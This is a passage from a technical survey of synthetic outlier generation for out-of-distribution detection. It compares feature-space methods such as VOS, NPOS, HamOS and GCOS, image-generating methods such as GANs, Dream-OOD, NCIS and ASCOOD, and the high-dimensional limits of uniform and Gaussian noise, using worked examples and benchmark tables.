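CIDER is the most useful comparison because it shows how much a tightening loss achieves on its own. HamOS improves on CIDER by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet-1K. Part of this gain may come from the ordinary classification layer that HamOS keeps. NPOS does worse than CIDER on two of the three datasets, and on ImageNet-1K it also does worse than the Gaussian method it was meant to replace.

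Li and Zhang also ran near-OOD tests. HamOS beat all the other methods when CIFAR-10 was the normal data and CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet were the outliers. When CIFAR-100 was the normal data, no method was clearly best.

### GCOS: leaving the data where it is thinnest

Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis (GCOS), the method of Karzanov and Detyniecki, starts from the fact that features vary much more in some directions than in others. A principal component analysis of each class finds perpendicular directions $v_i$ and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each. The leading directions that together explain 90% of the variance count as large and the rest as small. GCOS puts its outliers at

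$$z=\mu\pm\alpha v,$$

where $\mu$ is the class mean and $v$ is a small direction or an average of several.

The distance $\alpha$ depends on held-out normal images. At the start of each epoch, the program computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of their features,

$$S(z)=\sum_i\frac{\big((z-\mu)^\top v_i\big)^2}{\lambda_i+\epsilon},$$

with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. It records the 95th and 99th percentiles for each class. A binary search then finds the two values of $\alpha$ at which an outlier would reach those scores, and the program picks $\alpha$ at random between them. The intention is that the outliers should be neither hidden among normal data nor too easy to detect.

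Consider a class with two features, a mean of zero, and variances of 9 and 0.01. The first direction explains 99.9% of the variance, so the second is the only small one. If the class is exactly Gaussian, the two percentiles are 5.99 and 9.21. Along the small direction the score is $\alpha^2/0.01$, which gives

$$\alpha_{\text{inner}}=0.1\sqrt{5.99}\approx0.245,\qquad \alpha_{\text{outer}}=0.1\sqrt{9.21}\approx0.303.$$

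The outliers therefore fall between $(0, 0.245)$ and $(0, 0.303)$, or the same distance below the mean. A normal point at $(6, 0)$ is about twenty times as far from the mean, but its score is only 4.

If we replace them with round Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 around the same mean, about 19% of the noise lands inside the 95% region, among the normal data. About 76% lands beyond the 99th percentile, mostly many standard deviations out in the thin direction, where a classifier learns little from it. Less than 5% falls in the shell between the two percentiles, so most of the samples in this example are wasted.

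VOS does better in this comparison because its Gaussian has the covariance of the data. The least likely of 10,000 draws typically has a score of about 18, or 4.3 standard deviations, and it can lie anywhere around the ellipse, for example at $(9.1, 0.30)$. Like GCOS, VOS follows the ellipse, provided the classes share its shape. But GCOS places its outliers closer in, and only on the flat sides.

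GCOS outliers look less like normal images when the network has many features. Karzanov and Detyniecki's main network has 128. For an exactly Gaussian class, the percentiles would then be about 155 and 168, because the score adds up contributions from all 128 directions. An outlier displaced along one direction must get its whole score from that direction, so it lies 12.5 to 13 standard deviations from the mean there and exactly at the mean in the other 127. A slightly unusual normal image could have the same score, but no normal image has features arranged like that.

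The training loss pushes the energy of outliers above that of normal features by a margin. The formula for the energy again lacks a minus sign, but this time a result elsewhere in the paper suggests that the error is more than a misprint. In an experimental variant, Karzanov and Detyniecki used conformal prediction, which compares each test image's score with held-out normal scores, to obtain thresholds with guaranteed error rates. With the energy-trained networks, this variant's AUROC on dog breeds was 2.40%. They suggest that the cause was too few held-out images. However, a shortage of images creates ties, which push AUROC towards 50%. An AUROC of 2.40% means that the ranking was almost exactly backwards, which a reversed sign in the score would explain.

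### How well GCOS detects near-OOD inputs

Karzanov and Detyniecki argue that research has concentrated too much on far-OOD inputs, and they built four harder tests:

- Coloured digits, in which each digit has its own colour in training and a different one in the outliers.
- Ten dog breeds, with five other breeds as the outliers.
- Photographs of seven manufactured products from MVTec, with defective examples as the outliers.
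- Retinal photographs graded for diabetic damage, with other eye diseases as the outliers.

Only the dogs and the retinal images involve new classes in the usual sense. The table gives AUROCs computed with the energy score. The last column comes from a separate check with five random seeds.

| Test | No outliers | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 85.60% | 94.71% | 99.50% | 92.90% |
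| Dog breeds | 88.35% | 99.25% | 99.55% | 97.39% |
| Products | 94.86% | 80.37% | 95.61% | 98.71% |
| Retinal images | 69.74% | 70.52% | 79.23% | 76.60% |
| Average | 84.64% | 86.21% | 93.47% | 91.40% |

In the main results, GCOS outperforms VOS on every test. Over repeated runs, however, its mean scores fall below the single scores reported for VOS on digits and dogs, while its lead grows on products and shrinks to about six points on retinal images. Karzanov and Detyniecki report no repeated runs for VOS on these tests, so it is unknown how much its scores would vary. The GCOS average over repeated runs also falls just below the 91.97% of NCIS, which generates whole images.

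The dog test may also have had too few calibration images to position the shell reliably. The coloured digits had about 600 per class, a tenth of the training set. The same proportion of the 1,394 dog photographs would be about 14 per breed. Fourteen feature vectors can vary in at most 13 of the 128 directions, so in most of the small directions the shell's position would depend largely on the constant $\epsilon$.

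Another experiment isolated the effect of the outliers better by combining GCOS outliers with the loss from VOS. Compared with VOS, AUROC rose from 70.52% to 80.05% on retinal images, slightly above the full GCOS method, and from 99.25% to 99.42% on dogs, but fell from 94.71% to 93.21% on coloured digits. The retinal result is the best evidence in the paper for using low-variance directions, since changing the outliers alone improved AUROC by more than nine points.

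On the standard near-OOD pairs, however, Gaussian outliers did better than GCOS outliers when used with the same loss. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, Gaussian outliers reached an AUROC of 87.08% and GCOS outliers reached 83.63%. With the datasets reversed, the figures were 76.47% and 76.13%. The full GCOS method did worse than either, at 82.48% on the first pair and 72.53% on the second.

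GCOS showed little advantage over VOS on larger images. With 100 ImageNet classes and far-OOD test sets, its average AUROC was 94.3%, compared with 94.1% for VOS. For the PASCAL-VOC object detector, VOS had a higher AUROC on COCO and accepted fewer outliers. On OpenImages, GCOS had an AUROC 1.3 points higher but accepted 60.69% of the outliers, 9.4 points more than VOS. Generating the outliers also takes longer with more classes, from about 36 milliseconds per batch for ten classes to 3.8 seconds for a thousand.

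### The priors inside these methods

Each of these methods still needs a guess about where unknown inputs will land, and the guesses differ.

NPOS drops the Gaussian model of the classes but draws its candidate outliers from a spherical Gaussian around each boundary point, the kind of noise that did badly in the two-dimensional example. For networks trained from scratch, this noise has a variance of 0.1 per feature. With 128 features, a typical draw lies about 3.6 from its boundary point, while the feature vectors of normal data are scaled to length one. If the draws start from those scaled vectors, an outlier's position depends mostly on the noise and little on the local geometry.

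Tao and colleagues found that performance hardly changed across moderate variances, or as $k$ went from 100 to 500, which also suggests that fine local detail matters little. Very large variances reduced performance. They attribute this to overlap with normal data, but it seems more likely that the outliers became too easy to distinguish from normal data, because in many dimensions wider noise mostly moves points farther out, and the rejection step favours the farthest.

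HamOS is based on the assumption that chains should start in the space between neighbouring classes, but they may not stay there. In 128 dimensions a random push has a length of about 11, so three steps of size 0.1 move a point roughly 3.4 radians, slightly more than halfway round the sphere. Unless the code rescales the push, the first outlier in a chain lands nearly opposite the two classes. A chain that ran for long enough would produce something close to uniform noise over the permitted part of the sphere, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere is about equally far from any given point. Li and Zhang say they only want varied outliers and do not need the chains to converge.

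Their ablations support the choice of sampler better than the choice of where the chains start. Several related samplers worked well, but a simple random walk did worse. The seven settings they varied include the number of neighbouring classes and the length of the chains, but not the starting point.

GCOS relies on the most specific assumption, that unknown inputs depart from the data along directions in which the class hardly varies. Karzanov and Detyniecki do not report the obvious control, which would place outliers at the same scores along the high-variance directions. They varied the cut-off between high-variance and low-variance directions, and performance was best at 90% of the variance. It declined as the cut-off approached 99%, which leaves only the lowest-variance directions. Averaging over more directions also helped. If low variance mattered most, the lowest-variance directions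 alone should have done well, so the benefit may come from covering more of the space. The ablations do not vary the 95th and 99th percentiles that define the shell, although the shell is half of the method.

Li and Zhang (HamOS) and Karzanov and Detyniecki (GCOS) also disagree about the value of outliers between classes. Li and Zhang consider them critical for shaping the boundaries of the known classes. Karzanov and Detyniecki see it as an advantage of GCOS that, in a two-dimensional projection of their features, its outliers gather on the far sides of two neighbouring classes, while those of VOS also fall between them. Both groups derive their outliers from the geometry of the normal features, but that geometry does not determine whether an unknown object will fall between classes or on their far sides.

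## The case for generating whole outlier images and texts

A complete outlier image passes through every layer of the network, and people can look at it and judge whether it is a sensible example. A virtual outlier allows neither, because it is a feature vector that enters at the penultimate layer. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives inspection as a main reason for generating images, and adds that pixels carry fine detail that feature vectors lack. However, it is hard to make images that look realistic and still lie outside the known classes.

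### A generator trained together with the classifier

In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) first trained a network on two classes of points in a square whose sides run from −50 to 50. They also trained it to be uncertain at 100 outliers spread over the whole square, but it remained overconfident near the classes. When they instead drew the 100 outliers from an inner square running from −20 to 20, the network was confident only at the classes themselves. The inner square has 16% of the area, so only about 16 of the outliers spread over the whole square would fall near the data. This shortage would be far worse with images. Lee and colleagues therefore wanted outliers at the low-density edge of the data, and hoped that a network trained to be uncertain there would also be uncertain everywhere farther out.

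They used a GAN to find such outliers. Its generator $G$ turns random numbers into images, and its discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is a real training image. Both train jointly with the classifier, whose weights are $\theta$ and whose output is $p$:

$$\min_G\,\max_D\,\min_\theta\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p(x'))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\log(1-D(x'))\big]$$

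The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second measures how far the classifier's output on a generated image $x'$ is from the uniform distribution $U$, and it differs from the uniform-label loss of outlier exposure only by a constant, $\log K$. The classifier lowers this term by moving its predictions on generated images closer to uniform, while the generator lowers it by producing images for which those predictions are already close to uniform. The last two terms are the usual GAN loss, which rewards the generator for images that pass as real. Lee and colleagues expected these two pressures on the generator to balance at the edge of the data.

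In their tests, at the threshold that keeps 95% of normal images, the method raised the share of LSUN scenes detected from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 46.3% to 98.9% for a house-number classifier. On CIFAR-10 it also beat training on real outliers, but those outliers were all house numbers, which are a poor guide to scenes. The plain CIFAR-10 network was also unusually weak, with an AUROC of 40.7% on LSUN, worse than chance.

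The method did badly in later tests, including the comparison in which real outliers did much better. When Du and colleagues trained it on 100 ImageNet classes, it accepted 85.42% of outliers, while a plain classifier with the maximum-softmax score accepted 48.08%. Classification accuracy also fell, from 87.64% to 79.52% on the ImageNet classes and from 79.04% to 70.12% on CIFAR-100.

The objective suggests why. Once the classifier has learned to be uncertain about whatever the generator produces, the second term is close to zero and gives the generator little direction. The GAN loss then pulls the generated images towards the normal data. If they get there, the classifier learns to be uncertain about normal images, which would explain the loss of accuracy. The discriminator's steps raise the objective, which invalidates Lee and colleagues' argument that training is guaranteed to converge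 because each step lowers it.

Classifier uncertainty is also a poor substitute for low density, because familiar images can be ambiguous and classifiers are often confident about unfamiliar ones. In *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, Sricharan and Srivastava (2018) objected that the generator is trained to produce images the classifier is already uncertain about. They reversed that part of the objective so that the generator produced images that were unlike the training data but confidently classified. When trained on handwritten characters, the original generator produced complete characters, while theirs produced well-defined fragments. On natural images, their version improved AUROC by an average of about 12% across three test sets.

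Generated points may also fail to surround the data. They did surround it in the two-dimensional demonstration by Lee and colleagues, but the classifier had already trained on outliers there. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, ran the joint training without that earlier step, and the generated points covered only part of the edge even after much tuning. The loss rewards each point for lying near the edge but does not require the points together to surround the data. When Vernekar and colleagues placed outliers by hand all around the edge, the network was still highly confident at many points farther out, so uncertainty did not spread outwards as hoped, at least with this loss.

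A follow-up, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019), gets better coverage by moving every training example in directions that lead away from the surface where the data lie.

### Diffusion models and Dream-OOD

Diffusion models removed the need to train a generator alongside the classifier. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in steps, guided by an embedding, a vector that represents a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, the model used in most of this work, was trained on 5 billion captioned images from the web.

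Prompts for unknown objects are hard to write, so Du and colleagues alter the prompt's embedding. Their method, Dream-OOD, trains an image encoder to place each training photograph near the embedding of its class name. It then uses NPOS's sampling procedure to pick outlying points in that space, and substitutes them for the class name's embedding in the prompt. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from each altered prompt, a thousand per class, and the classifier trains on these pictures with the loss from VOS.

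On CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD accepted 40.31% of outliers, compared with 46.68% for NPOS and 73.98% for VOS. On 100 ImageNet classes, its AUROC was 92.02%, barely above the 91.64% of ReAct, a scoring method that needs no retraining.

In a more informative control experiment, Du and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of the 900 ImageNet classes that the classifier had not been trained on. Training with these images as outliers gave an AUROC of 87.84%, lower than the 89.46% that the energy score reached without any training outliers. Unfamiliar subject matter was evidently not enough to make an image useful for training. Du and colleagues believe that the best outliers lie close to the known classes. This result fits that view, but they did not measure how close the 900 classes were.

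### NCIS: using the diffusion model's own embeddings

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that Dream-OOD does not guarantee that its encoder is consistent with Stable Diffusion. An embedding that the encoder places at the edge of a class may therefore produce an ordinary picture of that class or an unrelated one. Their method, NCIS, obtains the embeddings from the diffusion model itself.

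For each training image $x$, NCIS starts from the embedding of the class name and adjusts it to reduce Stable Diffusion's error in removing noise from that image:

$$\min_{e}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\hat x_t,t,e)\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat x_t$ is the image with noise $\epsilon$ added at step $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise. The error is smaller when the embedding $e$ describes the image better. NCIS stops after three adjustments, which keeps $e$ close to the class name.

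Doorenbos and colleagues next look for the edge of each class among these embeddings. They train an invertible network $f(e,y)$ whose first few outputs are close to zero for every image of class $y$. The network preserves volume, so it cannot do this by shrinking all its outputs. They then fit a Gaussian to the outputs.

A small example shows the advantage over fitting a Gaussian to the embeddings directly. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and every image of a class lies on the curve $b=a^2$, with $a$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. A Gaussian fitted to these points has its centre at $(0,\tfrac13)$, where the class has no members. The map

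$$(a,b)\;\mapsto\;(b-a^2,\;a)$$

preserves area and straightens the curve. Its first output is 0 for every member of the class and 1/3 for the empty centre, so a Gaussian fitted to the outputs gives the empty centre a very low density. To make an outlier, NCIS draws a low-density point there, maps it back through the inverse of $f$, and puts the result into a prompt.

The images generated by Doorenbos and colleagues look more like the known classes than Dream-OOD's do. Examples include a boot with a leopard print for the class "leopard" and a hamster made of green clay. The share of outliers accepted fell from 40.31% to 10.84% on CIFAR-100 and from 38.76% to 33.89% on 100 ImageNet classes, with almost no change in classification accuracy.

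Much of the gain on CIFAR-100, however, came from how the program shrank the generated pictures to 32 by 32 pixels before the classifier trained on them. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels, while bilinear resizing blends neighbouring ones. The table shows the results of adding one change at a time, using 6,400 outliers.

| Resizing | How outliers are chosen | Embeddings | Outliers accepted |
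|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | NPOS | Dream-OOD | 48.8% |
| Bilinear | NPOS | Dream-OOD | 33.5% |
| Bilinear | Gaussian | Dream-OOD | 29.5% |
| Bilinear | Gaussian | NCIS | 20.2% |
| Bilinear | Invertible network | NCIS | 18.6% |
| Random mix of both | Invertible network | NCIS | 12.8% |

The two changes in resizing account for 21.1 of the 36 points. The new embeddings contribute 9.3, and the invertible network, the most elaborate part of the method, only 1.6. With the same bilinear resizing, NCIS still clearly outperforms Dream-OOD's procedure (18.6% against 33.5%), so better outliers do help.

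Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that detectors rely more on low-level image statistics than on what a picture shows, and they recommend mixing the two kinds of resizing during training. This may not remove the bias. CIFAR photographs need no shrinking at this stage, so the detector might simply learn to recognise outliers by the traces of either kind of resizing. A test on outliers without such traces would help to settle this.

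Computing the embeddings for CIFAR-100 took about 13 hours on eight data-centre GPUs, although using a fraction of the training images gave nearly the same performance.

In *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, Gao, He and Pu (2024) argue that full images complicate training and can lower accuracy, so they stop Stable Diffusion before its last step and train on its compressed internal representation. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, this raised the average AUROC from 93.68% for the plain energy score to 95.19%. With CIFAR-100 it reached 83.36%, slightly below the 83.67% of a nearest-neighbour score that used no outliers. The concern about accuracy applies much more to the GAN than to Dream-OOD, which lost only a tenth of a percentage point on each of its two datasets.

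### ASCOOD: damaging the object and keeping the background

Stable Diffusion is unnecessary if the training images can supply the outliers. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi) presents ASCOOD, which damages the part of a photograph that shows the object and leaves most of the rest alone. This suits two difficult kinds of outlier. Spurious outliers share a background with a known class, such as an empty lake when the classifier has mostly seen waterbirds on water. Fine-grained outliers differ from the known classes only in details, as one type of aircraft differs from another.

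The program computes how much each pixel affects the logit $f_y$ of the correct class, and changes the image in that direction:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,G,\qquad G=\frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial x}$$

The object's pixels usually have the largest values in $G$, so a large $\alpha$ distorts the object more than the background. The program can also set the smaller values to zero to protect the background. Adding $G$ raises the logit of the original class, at least for small changes, so the network tends to be confident about an image whose object is no longer recognisable. Training then pushes the network's output on such images towards equal class probabilities.

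Subtracting $G$ would do similar damage but lower the logit, making the example easier for the network. When the known and unknown classes were types of car, adding $G$ gave an AUROC of 91.86%, subtracting it gave 86.27%, and shuffling the important pixels gave 85.38%. For aircraft, the figures were 89.75%, 83.64% and 83.87%.

The table shows AUROCs for the maximum-softmax score of a plain classifier and for three methods that train on outliers.

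| Normal data | Kind of outlier | Plain classifier | VOS | Outlier exposure | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious | 77.18% | 78.65% | 92.63% | 97.48% |
| CelebA (portraits) | Spurious | 82.53% | 82.56% | 70.24% | 86.50% |
| Aircraft | Fine-grained | 80.53% | 85.37% | 82.86% | 89.75% |
| Cars | Fine-grained | 87.12% | 86.42% | 85.60% | 91.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | Conventional | 91.06% | 92.04% | 92.82% | 98.32% |
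| CIFAR-100 | Conventional | 78.48% | 81.42% | 86.84% | 91.35% |

ASCOOD is best in every row and hardly changes classification accuracy. But the real outliers did not always suit the task. For Waterbirds, they were photographs of cars, which contain neither birds nor lakes. On 100 ImageNet classes, ASCOOD had an average AUROC of 94.02%, against 90.35% for Dream-OOD. However, the two were almost equal on SSB-hard, the near-OOD set (83.91% and 83.30%).

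The loss matters as much as the images. Regmi also subtracts each feature vector's mean and then rescales the vector to a fixed length, which limits overconfidence. Without the rescaling, ASCOOD scored 88.73% on aircraft. Without the rescaling and with an energy loss, it scored 78.13%, below the plain classifier.

The method has its own circularity, because the network being trained determines which pixels define the class. If it has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water, $G$ will be largest on the water, and the program will alter the background and keep the bird. The Waterbirds result suggests this did not happen often, and the examples in the paper show altered birds. But Regmi started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which probably already recognised birds. Regmi acknowledges that when a network is trained from scratch, the method may not produce real outliers early in training.

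### Street scenes and texts

The strongest case for generating whole images is in object detection. VOS can change how a detector classifies a box, but it doesn't teach the detector to draw a box around an unknown object. Ilyas and colleagues therefore paint unknown objects into street scenes and train the detector on them as it would be trained on any other class.

They asked ChatGPT to "give a list of objects that are unusual for a street scene", and it returned 90 kinds, including animals and household items. Stable Diffusion then paints a randomly chosen kind over a known object or onto an empty stretch of road. It sometimes fails, leaving the road empty or replacing a car with another car. To catch these failures, the program shows the altered region to Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names. Grounding DINO also supplies an accurate box. When it finds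 the original class instead, the program restores the original pixels. This happened with 1,307 cars, and restoring them raised the detector's average precision on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. (Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are wrong.)

The final training set has 15,604 painted outliers in 10,702 images. Ilyas and colleagues trained a detector on it and compared the share of real unknown objects found on three sets of street photographs:

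| Test set | Known classes only | VOS | Painted outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% | 39.8% | 57.3% |
| LostAndFound | 28.7% | 17.3% | 64.6% |

On RoadAnomaly, the detector trained with painted outliers raised 1,222 false alarms, compared with 6,772 for the detector trained on known classes alone, but it found slightly fewer objects. Training with painted outliers also slightly reduced average precision on the known classes, from 42.2% to 40.6%.

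The best comparison is with Grounding DINO itself, which can find many unusual objects without any outlier training. Its average precision on RoadObstacle was 48.3%, and training on the painted scenes raised it to 54.3%. The gain on RoadAnomaly was larger, from 19.5% to 29.3%.

Language models can also write whole outlier texts. The main danger, as with resizing, is that a network may find what Hendrycks and colleagues call "easy-to-learn cues" to where a text came from, which makes the detector weaker. To avoid this when they used Wikipedia sentences as outliers, they had to make the sentences look more like the normal texts. Suppose the normal texts are hastily typed film reviews and a language model writes the outliers in tidy prose. A classifier could separate the two by punctuation alone, and would then accept a hastily typed medical question as a film review. Asking the model to match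 the reviews' length and style would reduce the risk, but it is hard to know in advance which cues a network will pick up.

### Whether the generator only hides the assumption

Using a generator still requires a guess about what outliers look like. Someone who samples uniform noise can state that guess in one line, but with Stable Diffusion it depends on billions of training images, the wording of the prompts, and details as small as the resizing method. Regmi objects that relying on a pretrained model's knowledge limits such methods in highly novel situations. Doorenbos and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that Stable Diffusion cannot produce realistic outliers for fields such as medical imaging.

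The objection also affects the comparisons, in which Doorenbos and colleagues describe NCIS and its rivals as using only in-distribution data. That is true of the photographs they collected, but NCIS relies on Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a collection far larger than 80 Million Tiny Images. NCIS therefore uses real outside images indirectly, which partly explains its lead over VOS.

Defenders can reply that every source of outliers involves a guess, and that a guess learned from real images should be closer to the truth than noise. They can also test parts of the guess. Ilyas and colleagues retrained after removing the twenty of ChatGPT's 90 kinds of object that also appear in the street-scene test sets. One detector's average precision fell by at most 1.5 points. The retrained Grounding DINO lost 3.6 points on LostAndFound, but it lost 4.1 when they instead removed twenty kinds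 that appear in none of the test sets. The loss seems to come from having fewer and less varied outliers, and the list did not have to predict the test objects.

Inspection only partly answers the objection. People can see that a painted "penguin" is really another car, and a second model can check thousands of such pictures automatically, neither of which is possible with virtual outliers. But traces of resizing are much harder to see, and Doorenbos and colleagues found them by retraining the classifier with different settings.

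## Whether simple distributions reach the places where real outliers lie

Uniform and Gaussian samples take almost no compute to generate, and the theory behind uniform noise holds for any number of features. But simple arithmetic supports critics' objection that when an input has thousands of values, these samples land so far from both normal data and real outliers that a network can reject them without learning anything useful.

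### Uniform noise in 3,072 dimensions

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values. If a computer draws each one uniformly between 0 and 1, a single value has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/12}\approx0.289$. The average brightness of the image then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.289}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx0.0052.$$

Nearly every noise image is mid-grey on average, with a mean between 0.48 and 0.52, while photographs range from nearly black to nearly white. Some photographs also average about 0.5, but they differ from noise in local contrast. Neighbouring values in a noise image differ by about 0.33 on average, and this average varies by only about 0.005 between noise images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly always much more alike, because they usually belong to the same surface.

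A network that measures only brightness and contrast can separate photographs from noise almost perfectly. Once it gives noise equal class probabilities, the outlier loss is at its minimum and stops changing the network. The learned rule ignores which object is in the image, so it treats a photograph of a moose as an inlier even if the training classes include cars but not moose.

The theorem that a classifier trained on uniform noise finds the density level set still holds, but it requires enough noise to mark the boundary. Suppose that photographs use only half of the range of each of their 3,072 values. They then fill a fraction $2^{-3072}\approx10^{-925}$ of the space, so the density at a typical photograph is about $10^{925}$. With equal numbers of photographs and noise images, the ideal classifier accepts every input with a density above 1. It therefore accepts an image $10^{900}$ times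 rarer than a typical photograph, which still has a density of $10^{25}$. For the classifier to reject images a million times rarer than a typical photograph, the training set would need $10^{919}$ noise images per photograph.

Raising the threshold after training reduces the noise needed, but the network must then rank images correctly in a region with no training images. The loss does little to train this ranking. In this example, the ideal logit for "normal" at a typical photograph is about 2,130, but a logit of 50 already reduces the loss there to $2\times10^{-22}$.

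Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, call classification against noise "particularly ineffective and inefficient in high dimensions" because filling the space would take massive amounts of noise. Density estimation has the same difficulty, according to *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025). Methods that look for a pattern shared by all normal data are less affected, since such patterns usually become only slightly more complex as features are added.

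Sipple (2020), in *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, treats the same geometry as an advantage, because with many features hardly any noise points fall among normal data and carry a wrong label. Suppose every feature of the normal data spans a range of length 1, and the noise extends 0.05 beyond it at each end. With $D$ features, the share of noise that lands in the box around the normal data is $1/1.1^D$. (The paper prints the ratio upside down.) That is 51% for seven features, 3% for 36 and $10^{-127}$ for 3,072. The labels do become cleaner, but noise near the normal data is also what marks the boundary, and with 3,072 features there is practically none.

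### Gaussian tails in 512 dimensions

Gaussian outliers in feature space avoid some of these problems because they are based on the normal features. VOS keeps the least likely of 10,000 draws for each class, but how far into the tail that draw lies depends on the number of features, $d$.

If we measure distance in standard deviations, the squared distance of a draw from the class mean is a sum of $d$ squared standard normal numbers, which has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. For 512 features, the mean is 512 and the standard deviation is 32, so a typical draw lies about $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$ from the class mean. One draw in 10,000 lies beyond about 25.3, so the least likely of 10,000 draws lies at roughly that distance.

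| Features | Distance of a typical draw | Distance exceeded by one draw in 10,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 265% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 95% |
| 128 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 24% |
| 512 | 22.6 | 25.3 | 12% |
| 1,024 | 32.0 | 34.7 | 8% |

Two-dimensional pictures of the method are therefore misleading. The last row uses the same number of features as the VOS object detector, whose virtual outliers would lie only 8% farther out than ordinary feature vectors.

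The virtual outliers also point in random directions. In 512 dimensions, a random direction is at 90 degrees to any given one, plus or minus about 2.5 degrees. Along a given direction, a virtual outlier typically deviates from the mean by 1.1 standard deviations and a normal feature vector by 1. Suppose an unknown object deviates by 8 standard deviations in one direction and looks ordinary in the other 511. No normal object looks like that, and no virtual outlier lands near it. But its distance from the mean is only about $\sqrt{511+64}\approx24$, which is less than that of the virtual outliers, and about 3% of normal vectors lie at least as far out.

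Real features are not exactly Gaussian, and VOS did improve detection, so the calculation does not prove that the method fails. It may partly explain why plain Gaussian noise in feature space improved detection nearly half as much as VOS did. It is also a reason to prefer methods such as GCOS that choose the direction of their outliers, provided they choose a useful one.

### When unfamiliar images look more probable than familiar ones

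An experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues shows how a detector that separates noise perfectly can still fail. They trained PixelCNN++, a network that predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels before it, on CIFAR-10. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives a density for the whole image, and they treated images with low density as outliers.

They then fine-tuned it for two epochs on photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. With $N$ for the number of pixels and $\ell$ for the negative log-density, the added loss was

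$$\max\big(0,\;N+\ell(x)-\ell(x')\big),$$

which vanishes once the outlier $x'$ is less probable than the normal image $x$ by a margin of one unit per pixel.

| Test images | AUROC, density alone | AUROC, after exposure to photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random extremes (every value the lowest or highest possible) | 44.2% | 56.5% |
| Blobs | 93.2% | 99.5% |
| Textures | 69.4% | 88.8% |
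| House numbers (SVHN) | 15.8% | 75.8% |
| Places365 | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| LSUN | 76.4% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.4% | 68.5% |

An AUROC of 15.8% means that in 84% of pairs the model assigns a higher probability to the house number than to the CIFAR-10 photograph, although it was not trained on house numbers. The likely reason is that house numbers often have smooth, plain backgrounds, which make each pixel easy to predict, and a small advantage per value adds up over the 3,072 values in an image. If a house number took 2 bits per value to encode and a typical CIFAR-10 photograph took 3, the house number would be $2^{3072}$ times as probable.

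This matters for uniform noise because Bitterwolf and colleagues proved a lemma that an ideal discriminator between normal data and uniform noise ranks inputs exactly as the true density does. If PixelCNN++'s density estimate is roughly right, a discriminator trained perfectly on noise would make the same mistake. It would always reject static but still rate house numbers as more normal than the photographs it was trained on.

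Even an exact density can mislead, so the problem may not lie only in PixelCNN++'s estimate. In the 512-dimensional Gaussian, the density at the centre is about $10^{111}$ times that at a typical draw, yet practically no draws land near the centre. A density-based detector would rate a point there as the most normal input. That rating is a mistake only if the user means more by "anomaly" than low density.

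The choice of reference distribution explains why photographs help. Suppose a model of photographs in general encodes the house number at 1.9 bits per value and the CIFAR-10 photograph at 3.1. Subtracting the CIFAR-10 model's figures of 2 and 3 gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio per value, which is −0.1 for the house number and 0.1 for the photograph. The photograph scores higher, as it should. Uniform noise takes 8 bits per value for every image, so using it as the reference gives 6 for the house number and 5 for the photograph, which is the wrong order. Unlike this constant, the figures from a model of photographs correct for the smoothness that all photographs share.

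### What a noise class learns

A direct test is to give a classifier an extra class for noise and see which other inputs it assigns to that class. Yu and Gao (2021), in *A Robust Classification-autoencoder to Defend Outliers and Adversaries*, trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits and 60,000 noise images, each a random blend of Gaussian and uniform noise. They also tested a CIFAR-10 version. The table shows the share of outliers that each network put in the noise class.

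| Test outliers | Digit network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of a similar kind | 99% | 99% |
| One random row, column or diagonal copied across the image | 97% | 92% |
| Noise in the middle of the image only | 3% | 23% |
| Images from the other dataset | 26% | 40% |
| Similar noise, each value altered by up to 0.1 to fool the network | 80% | 10% |
| Similar noise, each value altered by up to 0.2 to fool the network | 20% | 5% |

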